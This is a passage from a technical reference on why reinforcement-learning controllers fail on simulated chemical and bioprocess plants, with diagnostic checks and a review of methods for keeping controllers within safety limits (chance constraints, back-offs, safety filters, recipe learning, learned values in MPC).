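With nine actions, the learner almost never reaches a second step. This may partly explain why PPO failed so quickly on the antibody plant. It doesn't explain well why SAC and DDPG failed there just as quickly, because their outputs are normally bounded.

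ARS also has a problem with units. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) starts from a linear rule whose weights are all zero, so the first actions are close to zero. This is fine if zero means the middle of the range, but if the plant expects degrees Celsius, zero is below both the tank's coolant range (15 to 35) and the beer plant's range (9 to 16). With random changes of 0.02 to each weight and a tank at 51.3 °C, the first requested coolant temperatures would have a standard deviation of about 1 °C around zero, so the 15 °C minimum would be more than 14 standard deviations away (calculated for this reference).

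On atropine, the actions are deviations from normal flows, so zero is a valid action. ARS does seem to have lasted slightly longer there, about 120 steps over 100 runs. This fits the explanation but doesn't show exactly what Zhang and colleagues ran. They used RLlib, a widely used training library whose version of ARS can use a neural network in place of the linear rule.

In the forum thread *ARS produces actions outside of `action_space` bounds*, an RLlib user reports the same fault: 80–90% of actions fell outside the allowed range of −3 to 3, some as far out as 60. A reply explains that RLlib clips actions by default for PPO but not for ARS. The user then turned on clipping for training but still got invalid actions, which the thread describes as a possible bug.

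Sometimes the fault appears only in testing. In *Eval agent computes action outside of Environment Bounds*, Thomas describes a PPO controller that trained well in RLlib but then returned actions such as −0.16 and −0.6, although the range started at zero. The function for computing single actions had failed to convert them back to the plant's range, a known problem at the time. *PPO Policy not respecting action-space bounds* describes the same pattern with a saved policy.

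Other libraries have different defaults. According to Umeshraja (2025), in *How to set boundaries for action in reinforcement leaning?*, MATLAB's toolbox clips actions automatically for DDPG, TD3 and SAC but not for PPO. A ranking of algorithms under a strict action test may therefore partly reflect library defaults.

The check takes a few minutes. It involves printing the raw action at the first step, in training and in testing, next to the allowed range in the same units, and then repeating the test with Gymnasium's wrapper for clipping actions. If runs now get past the first step, out-of-range outputs were the problem. Since version 1.0.0, that wrapper has declared an infinite action range, so any code that rescales actions must take the real range from the plant environment inside the wrapper.

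### When every run scores the same

An algorithm that starts out failing everywhere may never recover, because it learns from differences between scores. This is easiest to see in ARS. In each round it changes the policy's weights $M$ in $b$ random directions $\delta_k$, tries each change forwards and backwards, and updates the weights by

$$M_{j+1}=M_j+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\Big[R(M_j+\nu\delta_k)-R(M_j-\nu\delta_k)\Big]\delta_k$$

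Here $R$ is the total reward of a run, $\nu$ the size of the change, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the $2b$ totals. If all the runs score −1,000, every bracketed term and $\sigma_R$ are zero, so the update is 0/0. In *Divide by zero*, pedronahum warned that this error occurs in the original ARS code when every early run earns no reward. RLlib's version skips the division, so the weights don't change.

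The next round tries new directions around the same weights. If one changed policy in 10,000 survived and each round had 64 runs, it would take about 156 rounds on average to find one (calculated for this reference). Mania and colleagues also describe a variant that ranks each direction by the better of its two runs and drops the worst directions. This stops a direction that failed both ways from affecting the update, but when every run fails, there is no successful direction to keep.

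Actor-critic methods run into the same problem by another route. They update the policy with the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic expected:

$$A=r+\gamma\,(1-d)\,\hat V(x')-\hat V(x)$$

Suppose every first action ends the run with a penalty of −1,000. The critic's estimate soon reaches $\hat V(x)=-1{,}000$, and $d=1$, so the advantage is zero for every action. The policy then changes only if the objective has another term. A3C and IMPALA usually include a small bonus for varied actions, which would widen the bell curve. This would make matters worse on the tank, where doubling the curve's width would cut the chance of a valid pair of actions from 47% to 15% (calculated for this reference).

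Discounting matters once some runs last longer than others. Suppose each ordinary step scores −1 and a failure scores −1,000. Failing at step 1 then totals −1,000 and failing at step 20 totals −1,019, so ARS, which adds up rewards without discounting, favours the earlier failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later failure totals about −844 (calculated for this reference), which is better than failing at step 1. A learner with a discounting critic can therefore progress from short runs to longer ones on the same reward that pushes ARS towards shorter ones.

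An algorithm can get the same score on every run without breaking a limit. On the beer task, PG seems to have left every batch unfinished at the deadline, for a total of −400 each time. If the same happened in training, the totals did not distinguish a nearly finished batch from a hopeless one. DDPG's batches seem to have failed sooner, for an average total of about −367. That is slightly better than −400, so the reward favoured failing early over reaching the deadline unfinished.

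A user can test for this by logging the standard deviation of the total scores in every training batch, along with the share of runs that end at the first step. If the deviation stays at zero over many batches, more training won't help until the user makes the scores differ, for example by clipping the actions or starting some runs under an existing controller.

### Noise near a limit and rewards at the limit

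An algorithm also needs some randomness to explore, and near a limit that randomness alone is enough to cause failures. Suppose an untrained policy holds the tank's outflow at 0.1 m³/min on average, with independent noise of 0.02 at each step, and doesn't correct for the level. The level then drifts at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 m after 100 steps. Under 1% of runs overflow when they start at the normal level of 0.659 m, but about a quarter do when they start at 0.857 m, the highest permitted starting level (calculated for this reference). A trained controller would correct much of that drift.

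ARS adds its noise to the policy's weights. Mania and colleagues found that small changes to a good policy could make a simulated humanoid fall early. As a result, the scores varied so much that, without dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the updates at round 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

Running the same policy with the noise on and off shows whether the noise or bad control causes the failures. If the failures disappear with the noise off, the policy is acceptable, and the noise needs to shrink near the limit. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they switched the noise off for testing, so noise could have caused some of the occasional failures in their results.

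A learner can also break a limit repeatedly when the most rewarding operating point is at or beyond it. A hot reactor may produce more, for example, so a good learner will move towards the temperature limit, where ordinary variation pushes the temperature over it. If the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 1 K, a controller aiming 1 K below the limit will exceed it in 16% of steps. Aiming 3 K below reduces this to 0.13%, but about 13% of runs with 100 independent steps would still include a breach (calculated for this reference). Real temperatures change gradually, so breaches would cluster in fewer runs.

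A reward that pushes the plant against its limit is an unlikely cause on the tank, where the reward pulls the plant towards the middle of its range. It's more plausible on the antibody plant, where the reward grows with output and has no ceiling, though it can't explain runs that end at the first step. Moving the limit slightly and retraining would test for this cause. If the operating point moves with the limit, the reward is pushing the plant against it.

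### Failures that begin before the breach

In the stirred tank, the controller can make the mistake that causes a runaway about eight steps before the temperature passes its limit. It may do everything right during those steps and still receive the penalty.

This makes learning harder in two ways. First, once the tank can no longer recover, every action leads to the same penalty, so the states that look most dangerous contain almost no information about what to do. The controller has to learn from differences between actions taken several steps earlier, while the tank can still recover. Second, the critic has to propagate the penalty back to those earlier steps, and if it learns from single steps, each update moves the penalty back by only one step.

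Second, an algorithm trained on few runaways can wrongly link cooling to failure. If the policy reacted late, so that full cooling came before most of the recorded failures, an inaccurate critic may treat full cooling as a cause. Enough data from earlier states would correct this, but when runs end at a breach, each failure supplies only a handful of such steps.

Researchers can find the decisive mistake by saving the full plant state at every step. After a failure, they restart the simulator one step before the breach and apply the strongest correction, then two steps before, and so on, until the plant recovers. The controller's original action at that step is the one to study. If the plant can't recover even from the starting state, the algorithm didn't cause the failure.

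### Actions that the records don't contain

Offline learning avoids the risks of exploration but has a failure of its own, the one that Zhang and colleagues attribute to DDPG and SAC. The critic's target for a recorded step is

$$y=r+\gamma\,\hat Q\big(x',\pi(x')\big)$$

The record supplies the reward $r$ and the next state $x'$. But $\pi(x')$ is the action that the new policy would take there, and the old controller may never have tried it, so the critic's value for it is a guess. Training then moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values, which favours actions that the critic overestimates.

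Suppose MPC always kept the tank's coolant between 25 and 29 °C, and the critic's errors for ten untried settings have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates is too high by 7.7 points on average. That error enters the target for the previous step, where the policy again picks the setting with the highest estimate. If nothing corrected the errors, the overestimate would grow to about 760 points at a discount factor of 0.99 (calculated for this reference). A controller learning online would try the setting, get a poor reward and lower the estimate.

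If a plant's tracking reward can never exceed zero, any positive value estimate is wrong. More generally, no estimate should exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the average estimate at the start of a run should be close to the discounted score that the policy then achieves. It also helps to measure how far the policy's actions lie from the recorded ones.

SMPL's results fit this account but don't prove it, because Zhang and colleagues report scores but not value estimates. On the antibody plant, offline DDPG scored 711 and offline TD3 708, while behaviour cloning (BC), which copies the recorded actions and has no critic, scored 1,323. Something about learning values made the controllers much worse than plain copying. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that online DDPG scored slightly better on penicillin because exploration had corrected the overestimates.

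### Errors in a model

MOPO trains its policy inside a learned model, so the policy can exploit any mistake in that model. Small errors also add up. If the predicted tank level drifts another 0.01 m too low at every step, it is 0.05 m too low after 5 steps and 0.5 m too low after 50, enough to hide an overflow. MOPO reduces the reward where the model's estimated uncertainty is high, but this doesn't help where the model is wrong and the estimate is low.

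The antibody plant is a hard case for such a model because it has 1,970 observed quantities. One competent controller produced all the records, so they probably contain few examples of what leads to a failure. Still, COMBO, another offline method that learns a model, scored 1,165 from the same records. COMBO lowers its value estimates for situations that the model generates, instead of relying on a measure of the model's uncertainty. The model alone therefore can't account for MOPO's score of −100, and MOPO's deduction for uncertainty or its settings may be to blame. Replaying the policy's actions in the real simulator, and noting the first step at which the results differ from the model's predictions, would distinguish a bad model from an invalid action.

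Hand-written simulators have exploitable errors too. In the antibody plant's simulator, for example, the death rate turns negative above about 37.4 °C. The cells' maximum growth rate, given by $0.0016\,T-0.0308$, also keeps rising with temperature outside the formula's valid range. Growth minus death therefore increases from 0.0267 at 37 °C to 0.0450 at 40 °C (calculated for this reference, before the effects of nutrients and waste). More living cells make more antibody, so a controller earns more reward by overheating the culture.

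An algorithm that finds a region where the simulator wrongly gives a high reward will keep returning to it, and will keep failing if a plant limit lies on the way. When a policy scores far above MPC, or repeatedly heads for the same corner of the operating range, the user should check whether every formula in the simulator still holds there. Rerunning the policy with a tighter solver tolerance will expose gains that come from numerical error.

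### Why the controller's records helped

SMPL's results include SAC and DDPG trained both from records and by trial, so these two algorithms allow the most direct comparison between the two ways of learning.

| Plant | SAC offline | SAC online | DDPG offline | DDPG online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred tank | −0.7 | −113.4 | −1.3 | −97.6 |
| Atropine | −181.0 | −16.4 | −203.1 | −141.0 |
| Penicillin | 2.6 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
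| Antibodies | 1,197.2 | −90.1 | 711.2 | −95.2 |

The records made a very large difference on the tank and the antibody plant, where online learners seem to have failed most. They contain thousands of steps with valid actions and a running plant, so an offline learner starts with differences in score that an online learner may never find. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues used the d3rlpy library offline and RLlib online, with different code and amounts of training.

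They write that every online algorithm did worse than the offline ones, but their figures contradict this. Both algorithms in the table have better online scores on atropine, although the rows for that plant may use different reward scales. On penicillin, online PPO scored 2.52, higher than eight of the twelve offline algorithms. The atropine ranking also depends on the measure, since none of the offline controllers failed there, while online SAC apparently failed about once in 100 runs.

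The offline methods that did best mostly stay close to the recorded actions. PLAS chooses from a compressed description of those actions, so it cannot easily produce very different ones. AWAC copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. It had the best score on both the tank (−0.10) and the antibody plant (1,374), ahead of MPC on each.

One variant of PLAS can adjust its actions slightly beyond the recorded ones. The adjustment helped on the antibody and penicillin plants, which have 1,000 recorded runs each, and hurt on atropine, which has 10,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it could do harm when the data set is small, but their scores show the opposite pattern. Differences between the plants could easily explain both results, so the size of the data set is a poor guide to whether to allow the adjustment.

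An algorithm that copies a controller also copies its failures. The tank's records have a mean reward of −3.75 and a standard deviation of 60.4, and BC's results were almost the same, at −3.58 and 59.8. If penalties account for that spread, between 27% and 37% of the recorded runs failed, although a few very low ordinary rewards would produce the same figures. AWAC's mean and standard deviation imply that at most 2% of its runs failed (all percentages calculated for this reference). Records that include some failures may be more useful than perfect ones if the algorithm distinguishes good actions from bad.

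Zhang and colleagues recommend starting with offline learning from an existing controller's records, and their results support this for the tank and the antibody plant. Elsewhere in process control, a survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a crystallisation study that inferred a policy from an expert MPC controller to reduce the cost of collecting data. It makes sense to run BC first. If BC fails at the first step, the fault is probably in the units or the code. If BC works but a more complex algorithm doesn't, it makes sense to check the value estimates or the learned model.

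### What newer comparisons add

Light tuning doesn't explain every failure. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compared PPO and SAC on an industrial compressed-air system. PPO converged quickly, while SAC failed to converge reliably even after some tuning. The paper attributes the difference to PPO's clipped updates, but it describes the comparison as quick and doesn't test that explanation separately. SAC did well in the home-heating study by Liebeskind and colleagues, so this result isn't a reason to avoid it on other plants.

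According to the same paper, RLlib now mainly supports PPO and SAC for continuous actions and has deprecated or stopped recommending older algorithms such as DDPG. Anyone who repeats SMPL's online experiments with a current version will therefore run different code, possibly with different clipping defaults.

Ramanujam and colleagues tracked violations during training on a production-scheduling task. The multiplier version of DDPG kept breaking inventory limits more than any other algorithm. The multiplier versions of SAC reduced violations about as fast as CPO and the multiplier version of TRPO. SAC and DDPG both reuse stored steps, so reuse alone can't explain why DDPG kept failing. All the algorithms broke the simpler limits on equipment use much less often, which suggests that the type of limit matters at least as much as the algorithm.

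*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, the polymerisation study, provides the best support for the claim that exploration is hard. Its recipe-based controllers stayed within the limits in testing, and very few of the direct controllers came close to doing so. The paper argues that a recipe needs far fewer decisions per batch, which makes it easier to find a policy that satisfies hard limits. The recipe also contains expert knowledge, though, and the comparison doesn't separate that advantage from the benefit of fewer decisions.

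Chance also affects whether training succeeds. Mania and colleagues trained ARS with 100 random seeds on each of six simulated robots, using settings already chosen for each task. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five robots and only 20% on the sixth. One failed training run is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm, unless it fails at the first step every time.

### From symptom to cause

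No experiment has confirmed any of these causes for SMPL's published failures. In the last column, "shown" means the fault follows from SMPL's equations or code, "inferred" means the scores leave few other explanations, and "plausible" means only that the cause is consistent with the failures.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Status for SMPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run fails at the first step | Actions out of range, in the wrong units or not a number | Print the first raw action, then rerun with clipping | Inferred for ARS on beer; plausible for the tank and atropine |
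| Actions are valid in training but not in testing | The test code skips the conversion to plant units | Compare both actions for the same state | Plausible; RLlib had this fault |
| All scores in a batch are equal and the policy stops changing | No difference to learn from | Log the standard deviation of total scores | Plausible for all the constant online failures |
| Failures stop when exploration is off | Noise carries the plant over a nearby limit | Test the same policy with and without noise | Plausible for occasional failures |
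| The plant runs along a limit, with brief breaches | The best reward lies at the limit or beyond it | Move the limit and retrain | Unlikely on the tank; plausible on antibodies |
| The last actions before a breach look correct | The decisive mistake came earlier | Restart from earlier states with full correction | Delay shown for the tank; its effect on the scores is unknown |
| Value estimates exceed any possible score | The critic overrates actions missing from the records | Compare estimates with actual scores, and run BC | Plausible for offline DDPG, SAC and TD3 |
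| The policy works in the learned model but fails on the simulator | The policy exploits errors in the model | Replay the same actions in both | Plausible for MOPO on antibodies |
| Scores are very high in one corner of the range | The simulator's formulas no longer hold there | Check each formula's valid range, and tighten the solver | Faulty formula shown for antibodies; its effect on the scores is unknown |

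## Keeping a controller inside its limits without relying on penalties

With a penalty, the designer chooses how heavily to penalise a failure and finds out the failure rate only after training. Some methods start from the failure rate that the operator will accept. Others check each action before it reaches the plant, or restrict the learner's choices so much that serious mistakes are hard to make. Most of these methods still include a penalty, but they depend less on its exact size.

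### Chance constraints

A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability. An individual constraint applies at one time step, while a joint constraint covers the whole run. For a temperature limit $T_{\max}$, the two are

$$\mathbb{P}(T_t\le T_{\max})\ge 1-\delta\ \text{ for each } t,\qquad \mathbb{P}(T_t\le T_{\max}\text{ for all } t)\ge 1-\alpha$$

If a controller has a 99% chance of staying within a limit at each of 100 steps, and violations are independent, only 37% of runs have no violation (calculated for this reference). If the violations all fall in the same few runs, the share of runs without one can be as high as 99%. The survey by Bloor and colleagues sets a separate probability for each time step, which may be enough for a product specification. For a reactor runaway, a joint constraint, which covers the whole run, is more useful because $\alpha$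 is then the highest acceptable per-run failure rate.

Boole's inequality connects the per-step and joint forms. It states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. A joint limit of 1% over 100 steps therefore holds if the chance of a violation is at most 0.01% at every step. This per-step limit is usually stricter than necessary, because a reactor that is too hot at one step is often too hot at the next.

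### Moving the limit inward

Constraint tightening trains the controller against a stricter limit than the real one. The gap between the two limits is the back-off. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, set it as follows:

1. Train a policy against the real limit.
2. Simulate many runs with randomly drawn plant parameters and disturbances. At each step, find the average value of the limited quantity and the value that, say, 99% of runs stay below. The difference is the first back-off.
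3. Subtract the back-off from the limit and retrain, starting from the previous policy.
4. Simulate again, and count the runs that stay within the real limit from start to finish.
5. Multiply the back-offs by a larger or smaller factor and retrain, until a cautious estimate of the success rate just meets the target.

Suppose a reactor has a limit of 420 K and the operator accepts failures in 1% of runs. The reactor runs hot for four steps of each batch, and the trained controller holds the average temperature exactly at its training limit during those steps. The temperature varies around that average with a standard deviation of 3 K, independently at each step. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the effect of the back-off.

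| Back-off (K) | Training limit (K) | Violations at each hot step | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420.0 | 50% | 94% |
| 7.0 | 413.0 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 8.4 | 411.6 | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 9.8 | 410.2 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

The first row shows why it isn't enough to meet a limit on average. The 7 K back-off is the distance from the average to the 99th percentile, so each step meets an individual 99% constraint, but nearly 4% of four-step runs fail. Multiplying the back-off by 1.2 cuts the failure rate to about 1%. Boole's inequality gives almost the same back-off, because dividing 1% among four steps allows 0.25% each.

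The designer doesn't know the true rates in the last column and has to estimate them from test runs. If $k$ of $S$ runs fail, the success rate is at least

$$F_{\text{lb}}=1-B^{-1}(1-\varepsilon;\;k+1,\;S-k)$$

with confidence $1-\varepsilon$, where $B^{-1}$ is the inverse of the beta distribution. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, at most four can fail if the bound is to reach 99%. The 8.4 K back-off would produce about ten failures and almost certainly miss the target. The 9.8 K back-off would produce about two and usually pass. Testing more runs would justify a smaller margin.

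Petsagkourakis and colleagues print $\varepsilon$ in their formula where the usual inverse beta function needs $1-\varepsilon$. Copied as printed, the formula would make 1,000 runs without a failure appear to guarantee a success rate of 99.999% at 99% confidence, when the correct figure is 99.54% (calculated for this reference). Their reported results fit the correct version, so the error is probably only in the text.

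The bound also assumes the policy was fixed before the test. A search that tries many back-offs may find a policy that passes by luck, so the final policy needs to be tested on a fresh set of runs. The searches by Petsagkourakis and colleagues took no more than 13 rounds.

Retraining matters because a new policy can change the spread as well as the average. A back-off can also be too large. If the reaction needs 415 K to proceed, a controller that stays below 410.2 K cannot run it.

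#### Calculating the margin from the variance

Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, calculate the first back-off from the predicted variance instead of from simulated runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the limited quantity and $\iota$ the allowed chance of a violation, the back-off is

$$b=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}$$

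The inequality holds for any distribution with that variance, so it has to allow for very unfavourable ones. In the reactor example, with $\iota=0.25\%$, it gives a back-off of 60 K, about seven times the 8.4 K that a normal distribution needs (calculated for this reference). Mowbray and colleagues therefore multiply the back-off by a factor between 0 and 1, which they tune by simulation. With a factor below 1, the inequality no longer guarantees safety, and the evidence for it comes from the test runs.

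### Results on simulated batch plants

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested their method on a simulated bioreactor in which a cyanobacterium makes phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The controller sets the light and the nitrate feed. Nitrate must stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of product to biomass also has an upper limit.

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) used the same process and a semi-batch reactor in which one reaction releases heat and the next absorbs it. The reactor's controller sets the feed rate and the jacket temperature ten times in four hours, and must keep the reactor below 420 K and its contents below 800 litres.

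Mowbray and colleagues controlled a simulated microalgae culture that makes lutein. Each run had three limits and six decisions, one day apart. The table gives the share of runs that broke at least one limit. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Study and plant | Allowed | Without back-off | With back-off | MPC without a margin | Product lost to the back-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
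| Petsagkourakis and colleagues: colorant, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | not tested | 2% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues: colorant, model learned from data | 5% | 76% | 3% | not tested | 11% |
| Pan and colleagues: colorant | 1% | 82% | 1% | 53% | 2% |
| Pan and colleagues: semi-batch reactor | 10% | 44% | 9% | 66% | 22% |
| Mowbray and colleagues: lutein | 0.1% | not given | 0% | 85% | not given |

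Tightening greatly reduced violations in all four direct comparisons. It reduced the amount of product only slightly on the colorant plant with known equations, but by more than a fifth on the semi-batch reactor. Pan and colleagues relaxed the target for the reactor to 10% because its limits were harder to satisfy. A 9% failure rate means about one batch in eleven broke a limit, which no operator would accept if 420 K marked the start of a runaway.

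These MPC controllers used average plant parameters and no safety margin, so they ran close to the limits and random variation pushed them over. A back-off would help them too, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning handles limits better than MPC. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out stochastic MPC, which accounts for uncertainty. Their MPC controller often found no solution that met the limits, and it scored lower than the learned policy (11.58 against 15.23).

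Mowbray and colleagues trained their policy in a model learned from 32 simulated batches, then tested it on the original equations with randomly varied parameters. All 500 test runs stayed within the limits. By the 3/n rule, that supports a failure rate below about 0.6%, but confirming the 0.1% target would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance will probably deteriorate if a batch starts from conditions that the training didn't cover.

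#### A separate prediction for each limit

Petsagkourakis and Mowbray put a penalty on the tightened limit into the reward. Pan and colleagues keep the limits out of the reward altogether. Their controller has one network for the ordinary value of an action, plus one for each limit that predicts the largest excess from now until the end of the batch:

$$\hat g_t=\max_{t'\ge t} g_{t'}$$

Unlike a discounted penalty, this maximum does not shrink when the breach is further away in time. An action that leads to a breach eight steps later has the same predicted excess as one that leads to the same breach immediately. At each step, a search picks the highest-value action among those whose predicted excess plus back-off is zero or less. If no action qualifies, a large weight on the excess steers the search towards the least harmful one.

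### Correcting an action before it reaches the plant

A safety filter sits between the controller and the plant. It takes the proposed action $u_L$ and looks for the nearest action from which the plant can stay within its limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write the search as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_L-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\;x_i\in\mathbb{X},\;\;u_i\in\mathbb{U},\;\;x_N\in\mathcal{S}$$

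Here $f$ is the plant model, and $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the allowed states and actions. The solver plans $N$ steps ahead, but the filter sends only the first action to the plant and repeats the search at the next step. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter passes it on unchanged.

The last condition requires the plan to end in a terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}$, a region where a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely, such as one around a stable operating point. Without that condition, a short plan could end just before an unavoidable failure. In the stirred tank, at the worst concentration, full cooling can keep the mixture within its limits from 68 °C but not from 69 °C. A filter that only checked whether the next temperature was below 100 °C would let the tank become too hot for full cooling to prevent a failure.

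The tank's level gives a simple example (all figures calculated for this reference). Suppose the level is 0.98 m, the inflow is 0.1 m³/min, and the learner's output is an outflow of 0.05 m³/min. The level would reach 1.013 m in one step, and the tank would overflow. The nearest safe outflow is about 0.070 m³/min, which brings the level to 1 m. An outflow of 0.1 m³/min then holds it there.

#### What the guarantee assumes

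The simplest version guarantees that the plant stays within its limits at every future step if the model is exact, a safe plan exists at the start, the terminal safe set is correct, and the solver finishes in time.

In the level example, an inflow only 5% higher than the model assumes breaks the guarantee, because the tank reaches 1.003 m. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full version allows for uncertainty by tightening the limits along the plan, so that the real plant stays within the original limits with a chosen probability. This requires a good description of the model's possible errors. They demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum, a much simpler system than a chemical plant.

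A filter also changes the system the learner trains on. Wabersich and Zeilinger treat the plant and the filter together as a new, safe plant on which any learning algorithm can train. Pan and colleagues object that the nearest safe action isn't necessarily the best one. For example, if the learner outputs a slightly unsafe feed rate, keeping that rate and increasing the cooling might be better. Logging every correction will show whether the learner relies on the filter constantly.

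#### When no safe action exists

If the search fails because the planned route no longer reaches the terminal safe set, the 2018 filter follows the rest of the last valid plan, then hands over to the known controller. This works if the model is exact. But in the level example, the old plan might hold the outflow at 0.1, and the higher inflow would keep raising the level by about 3 mm per step.

If the plant is already outside a limit, the filter's search has no solution, even when recovery would be easy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point out that a filter can therefore fail exactly when the plant most needs corrective action. The usual remedy is to compute the smallest unavoidable violations first, then find the action closest to the learner's proposed action that causes no larger ones. The limits on actions remain strict.

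This always produces an action, but it may not bring the plant back within its limits. Suppose the tank is at 1.003 m and the learner still selects a low outflow. According to the model, an outflow of 0.105 is just enough to bring the level back to 1 m. In reality, it only balances the higher inflow, so the level doesn't change (calculated for this reference).

The 2021 method makes the limits slightly stricter at each predicted step. If the next step's limit were 0.99 m, the outflow would be about 0.12 and the level would fall to about 0.993 m. Wabersich and Zeilinger also add a large penalty for plans that end outside the terminal safe set. They prove that, under their assumptions about the model and that set, the total predicted violation decreases until the original filter works again. The plant may still violate limits during this recovery. If full cooling can no longer save a reactor,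 the softened search can only find the least bad action, and the plant needs a separate interlock.

### Learning the settings of an operating recipe

Many batch plants follow a recipe, a fixed sequence of instructions such as "raise the feed until the tank holds a certain mass". Simple PID controllers carry out each instruction. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, from November 2025, the learner can change the numbers in such a recipe but not its structure.

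The recipe for the study's polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 settings, including how fast the feed increases, the reactor temperature setpoint, two weights of the temperature controller, and the conditions for moving to the next phase. The learner chooses the settings for one phase based on the plant's current state, and the simulator then runs that whole phase before the learner acts again.

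Direct learning requires many more decisions. The best direct controller's violations per batch and per state imply about 410 states per batch. If it set the feed and two cooling temperatures at each state, it chose more than 1,200 numbers per batch (calculated for this reference).

The study trained three versions of the recipe learner, one rewarded for more product, one for a shorter batch and one for both. It then compared all three with direct learning, a fixed recipe and MPC, using 50 starting states.

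| Controller | Batch time | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe, reward for more product | over 1 hour shorter than the fixed recipe | none |
| Recipe, reward for a shorter batch | over 1 hour shorter | none |
| Recipe, both rewards | over 1 hour shorter, and the best of the three | none |
| Best direct controller | longer than the fixed recipe | 6.32 per batch |
| MPC with an exact model | shortest of all | apparently 0.14 per batch |

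Most of the recipe learners reached at least a reasonable policy across the 96 combinations of training settings for each reward. They learned quickly, and the best ones had nearly stopped improving after 40,000 training iterations. The learners were fastest with the combined reward, probably because it gave them the most information.

The reward still included a large penalty for violations, but the direct controllers had one too, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference. The recipe structure also makes the controller easy to inspect, because an operator can read each phase's settings before the phase begins.

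The structure also has drawbacks. The learner can't change its settings once a phase is under way, so only the PID controllers respond to a disturbance. The recipe must also suit the plant, because if the safest way to run a batch needed a fourth phase, this learner could never find it.

The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes other ways to keep part of an existing control system. One builds the PID structure into the policy network. Another uses a learned policy to set economic targets, which MPC follows while keeping the plant within its limits.

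### Adding learned values to MPC

MPC handles limits directly, but it looks only a few steps ahead. A longer horizon takes more computing time, and its predictions become less certain. Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, use a learned value function to estimate the costs beyond a short horizon. Their controller minimises

$$\sum_{l=0}^{H-1}\gamma^l\,\ell(x_l,u_l)+\gamma^H\big[\mu(x_H)+\kappa\,\sigma(x_H)\big]$$

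where $\ell$ is the cost of one step and $H$ the number of steps in the plan. The learned part estimates the later cost, $\mu$, and its own uncertainty, $\sigma$. A positive $\kappa$ discourages plans that end where the estimate is unreliable.

Each training example pairs the state the model predicted, assuming no disturbances, with the costs that followed on the disturbed plant. The value function therefore includes the average effect of disturbances, so the controller doesn't have to calculate it while the plant is running.

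Li and Lee tested this on a simulated stirred tank in which the wanted product can react further into waste. The controller planned three steps of 18 seconds each and followed a changing concentration setpoint. With $\kappa=3$, adding the learned values to the MPC controller reduced the sum of squared tracking errors by 80.52% on average over five random seeds. The improvement is large, but the baseline is weak because it ignores everything after its 54-second plan. A comparison with a longer horizon would show how much of the gain needs learning.

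The experiment provides little evidence about limits, because the product's setpoint stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 mol/L, far below its limit of 2.4, and Li and Lee report no violation rate. They describe how to add a soft limit by including a penalty both in the short plan and in the costs from which the value function learns. They warn that soft limits and penalties on nominal predictions "do not guarantee constraint satisfaction for the disturbed plant".

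A nominal prediction assumes no further disturbances. In this reactor, random disturbances shift the product concentration by about 0.01 mol/L per step (one standard deviation, calculated for this reference). If the plan puts the next concentration exactly at the limit, the actual concentration will exceed it about half the time. A hard limit on the same prediction has the same weakness. Planning to stay 0.03 mol/L (three standard deviations) below the limit, a margin called a back-off, would reduce the chance to about 0.1% for one step if the model had no other errors.

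Li and Lee note that simulating more runs reduces sampling error but not the bias from a mismatch between model and plant, and that $\sigma$ doesn't measure this mismatch.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the designer needs | Work at each control step | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint tightening | a simulator with realistic variation | one network evaluation, or a short search in Pan's version | a tested success rate on the simulated plant |
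| Safety filter | a model with known error bounds, and a terminal safe set | an optimisation over several steps | the limits at all future steps, or with a stated probability, if the assumptions hold |
| Learned recipe settings | a working recipe, safe ranges for its settings and a simulator | a PID calculation | nothing beyond the test results |
| MPC with learned values | a prediction model and disturbed simulations for training | a short optimisation | the hard limits on predicted states, but not on the disturbed plant |

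Computing time matters little if the controller finishes well before the plant needs its next action. On the semi-batch reactor, Pan's controller took 0.03 seconds per action and MPC took 0.4 seconds, but the plant needed a new action only every 24 minutes. Even the stirred tank's six-second steps would leave enough time for either. Speed becomes decisive when the plant model is so large that the solver can't finish, as can happen with detailed models of batch reactors. Constraint tightening and learned recipes move most of the computation into training, which may have to be repeated whenever the plant changes.

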